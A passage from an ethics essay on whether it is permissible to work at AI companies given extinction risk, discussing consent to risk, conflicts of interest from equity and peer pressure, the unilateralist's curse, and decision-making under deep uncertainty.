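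In *The Paralysis of Deontology* (2021), Chappell considers the doctrine of double effect, which puts special weight on harm that people intend or use as a means. A shopper doesn't intend the crashes that her trip will lead to centuries later, so the trip is permissible under the doctrine. But AI developers don't intend to kill anyone either. Chappell notes that unintended harm can still make an act wrong if it outweighs the expected benefits, so a developer who relied on the doctrine would still have to weigh good against harm, but without the extra weight that favours abstaining. Chappell also suspects that people's objections to doing harm depend mostly on how vivid the harm is. They care more about a victim they can see than about unknown people in the distant future. If so, these objections are a poor guide to harm spread over billions of strangers.

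MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to aim at improving the very long-term future. The possible benefit of preventing human extinction is vast, so someone working to prevent it is no longer weighing a small immediate benefit against vast unknown effects. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this solution is extremely demanding, since it permits hardly anything else. It would also permit capabilities work by anyone who reasonably expected that work to reduce existential risk, which is what Thomas says about his job, but not the same work done for the sake of an interesting career. An online critique, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, objects that by their reasoning, acts that make a long human future more likely are almost certainly wrong, because a longer future gives an act more time to cause harm.

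A critic of AI companies could narrow the principle so that extra weight applies only when there is a specific reason to think an act will do harm. AI developers can describe how their systems might get out of control, and some have estimated how likely this is, whereas nobody can explain how a particular trip to the shop will kill someone. The narrower principle matches what most people think about both cases. It is not a complete answer, because nobody can describe the inside of the illusionist's box either. But the critic, like anyone else, may use a moral distinction before philosophers have finished defining it.

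### Risking people's lives without asking them

Surgeons can take risks with patients' lives because the patients have agreed. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares this with Altman's then-upcoming decision whether to release GPT-5. Altman was risking far more than four lives without a reliable estimate of the odds, and unlike the taxi driver, he had not asked the people he was putting at risk.

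Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 could also do far more good than a driver's jump that saves five minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 without causing a catastrophe, but people can still object to the risk it took, just as passengers who survive the jump can complain that the driver tried it.

Scientists had already gambled with everyone's lives at least once, in the Trinity nuclear test. Saunders was satisfied that calculations before the test had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Häggström is less reassured, because the physicists' report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, the year after the test, so it may not reflect exactly what they believed when the test took place. Either way, the programme was secret, and the public had no chance to object.

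Some people think a small risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in order to continue AI development, and sets his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2 per cent risk, the cumulative chance of extinction passes 50 per cent after 35 releases. Accepting a 2 per cent risk for himself also doesn't entitle Aaronson to accept it on behalf of a neighbour whose limit is one in a million.

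In medicine, informed consent means that patients understand the risk and can refuse. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, doubts that this could work for AI. If everyone had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to a new AI system, that would still be about 8,000 people. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

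A veto could also block a pause, since a patient with an incurable disease might object that he will die if AI is delayed. Someone who gives people a veto over building AI, but not over slowing it down, has to rely on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Slowing AI down allows the disease to kill him, whereas building AI might kill people who would otherwise have lived.

Häggström proposes democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters are well informed about it. He thinks we currently have nothing of the kind. Majority rule is usually a poor way to authorise endangering people, because the majority may impose the danger on others. It is more defensible here because voters who accepted a risk of extinction would bear it themselves. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so an American election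 couldn't settle the matter for everyone else. An agreement among many governments would come closer to doing so, though children and future generations still couldn't vote.

In 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Carlsmith didn't sign it. He said this was mainly because he wanted to think through what kind of public support should be necessary if the technology was already safe. But he supports the right kind of global ban until people know much more about safety. His hesitation is reasonable, because "strong public support" could mean anything from a favourable opinion poll to a treaty.

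A developer might argue that it doesn't need people's consent because building AI improves everyone's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a similar argument about an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Each resident of the community is as likely as any other to be the pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the community to use it. Their view seems harder to defend if every resident has voted for the ambulance, which suggests that such schemes are wrong partly because they are imposed on people who haven't agreed to them.

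Nobody has agreed to the risk from AI in any of these ways. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow the race to superintelligence. Polls are a crude substitute for a vote, but they make it hard for the companies to claim public support. The companies can still argue that if one of them stopped alone, people would face a larger risk from its rivals, which nobody agreed to either. That might justify continuing, just as the danger of waiting might justify a doctor in operating on an unconscious patient. But the doctor is supposed to do what the patient would want, and to stop and ask as soon as the patient wakes up.

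### Can someone do right inside a company that does wrong?

Carlsmith accepts much of this criticism. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He joined Anthropic anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well.

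These views are consistent. A rich person can campaign for higher taxes without paying more than the law requires, and Carlsmith can support a ban on something that his employer does. But paying only the required tax doesn't risk killing anyone. Supporting a ban isn't enough to excuse a person who imposes that risk, so Carlsmith also has to show that his own work is acceptable.

He thinks his background suits him to work on Claude's character. He gives some weight to the argument that this work matters little because the main danger comes from systems that disobey their instructions, but he still thinks the job is worth trying. He also sees working at Anthropic as a chance to learn how well his ideas about alignment work in practice.

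Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he says his decision to work there doesn't depend on this. A new employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, which is a reason to avoid harmful organisations. But he thinks a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh this. He knows people at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believes they do good there and are right to stay.

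Carlsmith says that even if taking such a job has good results, it may not be morally permissible, and he doesn't try to settle whether it is. He relies on a reasonably strong intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly, and mentions Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic. If he is right about them, working for a harmful company isn't always wrong. But his intuition is about colleagues he respects, so people who don't share his opinion of them have little reason to share his conclusion. It also doesn't show which other jobs are permissible.

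Whether the person's work helps cause the harm seems to matter most. Suppose a factory is poisoning a river. One chemist improves the process that produces the poison, and another measures the poison in the river and tells the town what she finds. They have the same employer, but only the first is helping to poison the river. Hubinger looks more like the second chemist, provided his research doesn't mainly help Anthropic build stronger models. So does Carlsmith, although a better-behaved Claude is also a better product. An engineer who makes Claude more capable looks more like the first, and she needs to justify adding to the risk. Anthropic's executives decide whether to impose the risk at all, so Carlsmith's reasons for joining don't excuse them.

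People can also contribute by lending a company their reputation. Carlsmith admits that joining Anthropic might lead others to trust it more than they should, and he published his doubts partly to prevent this. That helps his readers, but many more people will hear only that a philosopher who worries about extinction chose to work there. A safety researcher who takes a similar job could reduce this problem by continuing to criticise the company in public.

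### Blame and stigma

Many AI developers don't believe that their work is dangerous. Thomas argued in the online discussion that, for this reason, they usually don't violate a moral principle by taking a job at an AI company. Someone answered that ignorance of the consequences doesn't remove responsibility. A person who campaigns for a politician he believes in bears some responsibility for repairing the damage if that politician goes on to cause thousands of deaths, and so does someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud.

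Thomas agreed that it could be fair to accuse AI employees of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious moral failing. But he objected to calling people evil as though they meant to cause a disaster. He thought most people would make the same mistake. His critic replied that most people don't, because they don't work at AI companies, and that anyone clever enough to find and seek a position of great power has a duty to use it well.

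The critic is right that good intentions aren't enough, but the examples are limited because people can repay the victims of a fraud, whereas nobody will be left to clean up after an extinction. Developers therefore have to take their responsibility seriously before anything goes wrong, by looking hard for evidence that they are mistaken. Thomas and the executives who signed the statement on extinction risk also can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't believe in the danger. Häggström lists other explanations for the executives' behaviour, such as commercial pressure and the belief that someone else would build the technology anyway, but adds that these explanations don't excuse it.

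The psychologist Geoffrey Miller goes much further, calling on critics to stigmatise and ostracise everyone who leads, funds or works in the industry. He includes the companies' safety researchers, whom he accuses of providing good publicity. He would accept people back if they left, exposed what they had seen and joined the campaign against superintelligence. Miller argues that a decade of polite discussion has failed, and that nobody will believe critics who say their children are in danger but won't condemn the people responsible. When Thomas suggested that it takes a smaller moral failure to work for an AI company than for a tobacco company, Miller answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion.

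Those numbers compare actual deaths with possible ones, but a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, so Miller's point about scale holds. His point about sincerity is weaker, because someone can be terrified of AI and still think that shaming its developers would backfire.

One participant in the discussion thought critics should call the work evil but not the people who do it, because condemning people makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Another agreed that most employees of the big AI companies were contributing to an atrocity but hesitated to call them evil, partly because, if he was wrong, it would be hard to make amends to someone he had helped ostracise. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that comparisons with Nazis in the same discussion made him less willing to talk to people who held such views. He was responding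 to the harshest version of the criticism, but he is the kind of insider critics most need to persuade.

Stigma will probably most affect people who care what critics think of them. If it drives out researchers like Hubinger, the companies will lose some of their most credible internal critics and keep the employees who never worried about extinction. Stigma would do less damage if critics focused on discouraging students and engineers from taking capabilities jobs, since people who turn down a job aren't leaving a company to less worried colleagues.

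## How far can developers trust their own estimate of their impact?

People who expect a capabilities job to do harm often turn it down, so those who accept one mostly expect it to do good or haven't thought about it. Their estimates can be honest and still be too high. Pay, status and colleagues who share an estimate may push it up. Even without these influences, a company doing harmful work will mostly hire people who overrate that work, because the others don't apply.

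### Money and status

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares in the company. The reader thought anyone who helps judge Claude's character should first make sure they won't lose a fortune if they conclude that further training is unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. If Anthropic dropped out of the race, employees with shares could lose a lot of money. That might bias their beliefs, or they might see the danger clearly and still put their own interests first. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly because he could donate the money. He also wanted security, help for his family and the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and he acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He might give the shares up later.

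Carlsmith was also unsure what general rule would be best. If only safety staff refused equity, they would earn far less than the people who make models more capable, and fewer good researchers would choose safety. This is a good argument against expecting safety staff to take a large pay cut, but a company could avoid the cut by paying them the equity's value in cash, which he mentions as an option.

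Planning to donate the money doesn't remove the conflict of interest. One employee said that Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that early staff donate, up to half of what they hold. If an employee has $1 million in shares and pledges half, charities will get $2 million, including the company's contribution. If the share price then falls by a fifth, and the contribution falls with it, she loses $100,000 and the charities lose $400,000. The more she cares about those charities, the more she has to lose by recommending something that would hurt the company.

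Another Anthropic employee with equity wrote that they hardly ever thought about its value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

Experiments have found that knowing which side they are on changes how people read evidence. In 1995 the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with two colleagues, gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, so nobody gained from a biased prediction. Then they tried to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28 per cent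 failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle.

Professionals' judgments can be self-serving too. Loewenstein, Max Bazerman and Don Moore described in 2002 how 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged ambiguous accounts. The auditors were about 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them, even though no real client or fee was involved.

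These experiments don't show how much owning shares distorts judgement at an AI company, and the employee may be right that the effect is tiny. But they can't find this out by introspection. The effect of one person's work on the risk of extinction is also much harder to judge than a set of accounts, which leaves more room for wishful thinking.

Some employees also stay longer than they think they should because the pay is so high and often rewards them for staying, according to 80,000 Hours. People call this "golden handcuffs". One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move said Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. Someone who stays for the money has a reason to persuade herself that the work is good, because otherwise she would have to think badly of herself.

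### The views of colleagues

The employee who played down the shares admitted to other sources of bias, including a stable, high-status job, the pull of being an insider and the influence of the people around them, and was sure that the shares were only a tiny part of their total bias. Another participant recalled a similar argument, that having all your friends and colleagues believe something compromises your judgement more than equity does. The participant thought this might be true, but concluded that safety staff should refuse the equity and also have a plan for resisting the social pressure. That seems right, because having a large bias doesn't justify adding a smaller one.

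The psychologist Solomon Asch measured this kind of pressure in the 1950s by asking people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. When everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about 37 per cent of the time. Some told him afterwards that they had known it was wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about what people will say than about what they believe. But Asch's subjects could see the lines, while an engineer who wonders whether her work makes extinction more likely has no evidence that clear, and she is with her colleagues for years.

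Carlsmith thought he had some protection, because he had published many of his views on AI before he joined Anthropic and planned to stay in touch with people who disagree about AI. But he refused to commit to never moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn something from them. This is reasonable, because Anthropic's staff know things that outsiders don't. But it is hard for an employee to tell whether an argument changed her mind or working at the company did. She can check by writing down the argument that persuaded her and showing it to someone who has never worked there.

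### Who takes the job in the first place?

A new employee may be reassured to find that hundreds of intelligent colleagues think the work does good. Suppose 1,000 engineers consider joining a harmful project whose true value is −1 on some scale. Each independently estimates that value with a standard error of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −2 and 0. Nobody is biased, and engineers join only if their estimate is above zero.

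Of the 1,000 people, about 160 will join. If one of them asks the others, they will all say that the project does good, and their average estimate will be about +0.5. The 840 who thought it harmful work elsewhere. People also leave when they change their minds, as Coxon and Chughtai did, so a company's remaining staff can agree again even after some of their colleagues have lost faith.

This is why 80,000 Hours warns applicants that most employees will speak honestly about the good the company does but "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions". It suggests looking at costly actions, such as large expenditures, instead of statements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York legislator who similarly doubted what companies say, arguing that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

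Critics of AI have the same problem. If the project's true value were +1, about 160 of the 1,000 engineers would think it harmful, and those who joined a campaign against it would find that everyone there agreed with them. An engineer could learn more by comparing the reasons of people who turned down the job with those of people who accepted it. The sorting is less complete in real life than in the example. Hubinger and Marks work at Anthropic and are openly worried, and many people take jobs at AI companies without estimating their effect on the world.

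### The unilateralist's curse

In the example, a harmful project attracts 160 engineers. Some projects need only one person or company to go ahead, so a single overoptimistic estimate is enough to start a harmful one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that five actors could each launch a project with a true value of −1. Each makes an independent estimate with a standard error of 1 and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. To make that mistake, an actor has to overestimate the value by more than one standard error, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58 per cent. In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly approving the project,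 the chance that somebody launches it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Actors who could go ahead alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

All these actors want what is best for everyone, and on average their estimates are correct. The project goes ahead because the most optimistic of them decides. Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

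Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, may have been an example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion. He first resolved to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists did the same. When war broke out he changed his mind and told the people he worked with. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project, but they don't claim to know whether he was wrong to tell them.

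In AI, the curse fits best when one actor can do something irreversible. If twenty companies each have a model that could help people make pandemic viruses, and one publishes its weights, it no longer matters that the other nineteen were careful. An engineer is in the same position if she and a few others have separately discovered a much cheaper way to train models, and any of them could publish it.

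The curse fits a company's decision to train its next model less well. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, but according to the race argument it does. They also assume that one actor's decision is enough to launch the project, but when four companies are already racing, a fifth only changes how fast or how carefully they go. The heads of these companies have read the same research, and several used to work together, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five always made the same error, the chance of a bad launch would stay at 16 per cent however many of them there were, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. The model also leaves out profit, which may lead a company to launch a project that it believes is bad for the world.

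### Acting alone to stop AI

The curse also applies when one actor can block something good. Suppose a coordinated pause needs the consent of five companies and has a true value of +1. With the same errors as before, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one company will sincerely judge the pause harmful and refuse. This is another reason for such an agreement to leave out companies that are too far behind to matter.

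The curse can also affect people who fear AI. In 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman. *You can't trust violence*, a post by a campaigner against AI development, condemns such attacks and argues that they discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent and make international cooperation harder. If 5,000 people are terrified of AI and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding that violence would help, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one will. Anyone who reaches that conclusion should notice that nearly everyone who shares her fears has rejected it, and infer that she is the one who is mistaken.

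Some people have imagined a careful team building powerful AI first and using it to shut down every other project by force, which they call a pivotal act. According to *"Pivotal act" intentions*, even planning this would do damage, because team members would distrust each other and feel pressure to act rashly before competitors could stop them. Resigning is much less dangerous, because an employee who is wrong to leave has decided only for herself.

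Acting alone has often done good, though. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, among others, and argues that people already have too many reasons to conform. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that following the majority might not have improved history on the whole, but suggest that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. The post replies that the dangers are widely understood where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology. This argument applies poorly to AI, because the people building it disagree about how dangerous it is.

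### Correcting the estimate

An engineer can start by discounting her own estimate. Her decision to launch a project matters only if nobody else has launched it, and in that case the others probably thought it was bad. So she should ask what the project is likely to be worth if she is the most optimistic person who could launch it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad projects are equally common and the errors are as large as in the example, each of four actors should go ahead only when her estimate is above 1. If all five actors in the example followed that rule, the chance that the harmful project is launched would fall from 58 to 11 per cent. A project with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 97 per cent of the time.

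But if all the others are also discounting their own estimates and holding back out of caution, their silence no longer shows that they think the project is bad, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains. Suppose fifteen scientists could each publish a risky paper, and each one's first impression of whether it would do good is right 75 per cent of the time. By the post's formulas, perfectly rational scientists with a favourable impression would publish with a probability of only about 15 per cent. A harmful paper would then come out 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they all followed their first impression, but a good paper would go unpublished 18 per cent of the time. If the fifteen took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

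Discounting an estimate for the influence of money is harder still, because nobody knows how large the bias is. In later versions of the lawsuit experiment, warning people about the bias didn't reduce it. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700. An engineer could similarly write down the best reasons to think her job is harmful before she estimates its value. The corrected estimate would still have to meet whatever standard of confidence she accepts.

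Outside judges can help because their income doesn't depend on the answer. In the example with five actors, a majority vote would approve the harmful project only 3 per cent of the time. But it matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A vote among five AI companies would leave out everyone who considered founding one and decided against it.

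It is also hard to find judges who know enough about AI and have no connection to the companies. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, co-founded its largest funder. This doesn't show that its advice is biased, but a reader who wants an independent opinion has reason to consult another source as well.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove its effect on advice. In 2005 Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers look closely at jars of coins and advise people who had to guess the jars' value from a distance. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high suggested about $20 when this was kept secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised also guessed higher when they knew about the conflict, because they didn't discount the advice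 enough to offset the higher suggestions.

### Making it possible to leave

Employees can also decide in advance what would make them quit. In a discussion of Saunders's principles, one participant suggested that people at AI companies should know how likely a pause campaign would have to be to succeed before they would leave to support it. Carlsmith said he would see it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if working there kept him from doing roughly the public writing he wants to do.

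Conditions for resigning are most useful when they are easy to check. An employee who resolves to leave "if the company becomes reckless" can redefine recklessness every year. She could instead resolve to leave if managers move her from safety to capabilities work for more than three months, or if the company releases a model that its own safety team has called too dangerous. Even clear conditions are easy to abandon, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its written promise to pause. She may also have good reasons to revise them, since nobody can foresee every danger. She could therefore give a copy of her conditions to someone outside the company and agree to explain any change before making it.

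A developer will find it easier to keep a promise to quit if she can afford to. 80,000 Hours advises employees to avoid financial commitments that would make it hard to quit. Carlsmith plans to live so that he would still be comfortable if he left Anthropic or if its shares lost their value. Savings reduce the fear of leaving, but they don't stop her from wanting more money, and they can't replace the job's status or colleagues she likes.

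Friends outside the company can help an employee resist group pressure. 80,000 Hours warns against talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success. In Asch's conformity experiment, people went along with the group's wrong answer about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right one. But if all of an employee's outside friends campaign against AI, she would be exchanging one group's pressure for another's, so some of her friends should have no stake in the argument.

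## How should someone act who cannot tell whether their work helps or harms?

An engineer can correct for the influence of her salary, her colleagues and her optimism and still have no idea whether her work makes extinction more or less likely. The earlier calculations assumed she could put a probability on doing good, such as 70 per cent. Without that probability, she can't calculate an expected value or tell whether she has met a confidence threshold.

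Not knowing what will happen is different from not knowing the odds. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but knows the chance of each number. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if it is more likely. People seem to dislike betting when they don't know the odds.

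The engineer is in a worse position than someone drawing from the urn, who at least knows which colours could come out. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses "deep uncertainty" for situations where people have little evidence, no record of how often similar choices turned out well, and no full list of the factors that matter.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Cluelessness means having no good grounds to say whether an action will do more good than harm. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are always in this position. *The Cluelessness Objection* illustrates the worry with a doctor who saved a pregnant woman many centuries ago, not knowing that Hitler would be one of her descendants. Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide anyone, because nobody has any idea what most of an act's consequences will be.

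In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves agrees that nobody can foresee most consequences of an act. She rejects the comforting reply that these effects fade over time, because even a short delay can change who is born, as in the paralysis argument. She also rejects the reply that good and bad surprises will nearly cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will typically be about 80 units above or below zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit of helping an old lady across the road.

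However, Greaves thinks this is harmless in what she calls simple cases. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. Since neither possibility is more plausible, they cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't. The foreseeable benefit is then enough to decide whether to help her.

Greaves's argument relies on giving two possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than the other. Many philosophers distrust this principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. If all you know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the possible colours into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that the principle can fail in such cases and still hold in clear ones, such as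 the toss of an unfamiliar coin. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

*Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) answers Lenman differently. It argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better results, even though people can't foresee the distant effects of each act. An online reply, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that results would still matter even if nobody could predict them.

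### Why AI work is a harder case

In Greaves's complex cases, there are systematic reasons to expect one option's less predictable effects to be much better than the other's, systematic reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Foreign aid like this may weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. The nets also save children's lives, which probably increases the population, and that could be good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so nobody can assume they cancel out.

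Work on AI has the same structure:

| Work | Why it might lower the risk | Why it might raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | Researchers get more realistic systems to study, and less computing power lies unused | People have less time to make AI safe |
| Making models follow instructions | Developers can correct them more easily | Companies earn more and build faster, and a dictator could get an obedient system |
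| Publishing a safety method | Every company can use it | Companies may use it mainly to make better products |
| Warning the public | Voters may demand stricter rules | Governments may decide that AI is a weapon worth racing for |

Even people who assess AI projects professionally can find it hard to tell whether a project will do more good than harm. In a discussion he started, MichaelStJules quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who said that whenever he investigated an AI-related project, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good.

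In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes used darts to illustrate the worry that safety research could increase suffering. The bullseye is an AI that wants what people want, and missing the board gives an AI with random goals. Some areas of the board score far below zero, representing an AI that almost shares human values but causes vast suffering. In 2019, for example, a sign error at OpenAI led researchers to train a language model to write the text that people would rate worst. If developers would otherwise miss the board, helping them aim better could do harm. Byrnes thinks they will hit the board anyway, because everyone wants AI to do roughly what they ask, so better aim should help. MichaelStJules was not convinced that better aim would help even in that case.

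Someone who is unsure can sometimes use rough numbers to settle part of the question, such as whether other existential risks are a reason to hurry AI development. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a rough guess that each year of safety research lowers the risk from superintelligent AI by about one percentage point, whereas a year's delay adds only about 0.001 percentage points of risk from nuclear war. The danger from new technologies such as engineered viruses is much harder to quantify.

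Arguments on both sides don't prove that someone is clueless. Salespeople at an AI company can give reasons why their work might reduce the risk, but most of these are much weaker than the reasons to think it speeds up AI. An engineer whose safety research also improves the company's products has a better claim to be clueless.

### Making a best guess

Suppose an engineer is considering a five-year job. Compared with her best alternative, the job will do either 1 unit of good or 1.2 units of harm each year, for a total of 5 units of good or 6 of harm.

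If she settles on a probability that the job helps, she can choose the option with the higher expected value. At 60 per cent the job is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = +0.6, so she should take it. At 50 per cent it is worth −0.5, so she should decline. But the decision changes at about 55 per cent, and she may have no reason to choose 60 instead of 50. Kollin and colleagues think a precise figure would misrepresent what people in her position believe, because the evidence those people have is compatible with many probabilities.

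Someone who cannot tell whether her work helps or harms still has to choose, and making a best guess at least requires her to state her assumptions. One participant in a discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argued that however vague people are about two problems, their average estimates for the two will surely differ. Greaves notes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure as her complex cases, yet most people learn to live with some arbitrariness in these decisions. She suggests that being paralysed by charitable choices may be as unreasonable as being paralysed by these personal ones, or that something else explains why charitable choices feel so hard.

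### Using a range of probabilities

The engineer could instead use a range of probabilities, such as 30 to 70 per cent, and rule out an option only if another is at least as good across the whole range and better somewhere in it. The job is worth −2.7 at 30 per cent and +1.7 at 70 per cent. Taking it is therefore worse than declining at the low end and better at the high end, so this rule permits both.

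The rule can still exclude some jobs. If another company offered the same possible good with only 4 units of possible harm, that job would be better at every probability in the range, and she shouldn't take the first one. A little more evidence could also settle whether she should take the first job. If it narrowed the range to between 55 and 70 per cent, the job would come out slightly ahead even at 55 per cent, and she should take it.

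The rule can permit both options without implying that they are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to the job would make it the better choice. But if the company promised an extra precaution worth 0.5 units, the job's value would range from −2.2 to +2.2, and the rule would still permit both.

The main objection is that the rule permits too much. The vaguer an engineer's beliefs are, the more she may do, and once either choice is morally permissible, she can easily let a high salary decide. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a sharper objection in 2010. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if a claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. The second pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your probability for the claim runs from 30 to 70 per cent, the rule lets you refuse both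 bets and lose the sure profit. Similarly, a funder could reject one project that is useful only if dangerous AI is close and another that is useful only if it is far off, even if funding both would certainly do good.

Greaves considers two other ways to use a range of probabilities. The first forbids any option that is worse than another at some probability in the range, so it would forbid the engineer both from taking the job and from declining it. Under the second, there is no definite answer to whether she may take it. Greaves thinks the second approach is the better explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But it gives the engineer no more help in choosing.

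### Avoiding the worst case

Someone who doesn't trust any of the probabilities could ignore them and choose the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule called maximin. This rule doesn't help her decide, because humanity could go extinct whether or not she takes the job, so the worst result is the same either way. Maximin would favour declining if it compared the job's possible effects on the risk, since the job could do 6 units of harm, but it compares the worst outcomes that could happen.

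She could instead compare how much she might regret each choice. If she takes the job and it does harm, the world is 6 units worse off than if she had declined. If she declines a job that would have helped, the world is 5 units worse off than if she had taken it. To minimize her largest possible regret, she should decline. But if the possible harm were 4 units, she should take the job under the same rule, even if harm were almost certain.

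The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who looks only at the worst case would refuse a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. His example shows that it is unreasonable to ignore probabilities people roughly know. It is less convincing when nobody knows them, but an engineer usually knows something about how likely her work is to do harm. She would be ignoring that knowledge if she treated a one-in-a-million chance of harm the same as an even chance.

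### Taking precautions

The precautionary principle is a more moderate response to unknown odds. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when something threatens serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Applied to AI, the principle would favour delaying an irreversible step even if nobody has yet proved it dangerous.

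The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because every option carries risks. Kollin and colleagues cite two examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich: cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. A precaution against AI could also backfire, and declining a job in AI isn't neutral.

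The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to limit the principle to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and can avoid an unacceptable outcome by being cautious. The engineer may meet the first condition. The second is doubtful, since a sick person may care a lot about the cures AI could bring. The engineer may also fail the third, because declining the job doesn't guarantee humanity's survival.

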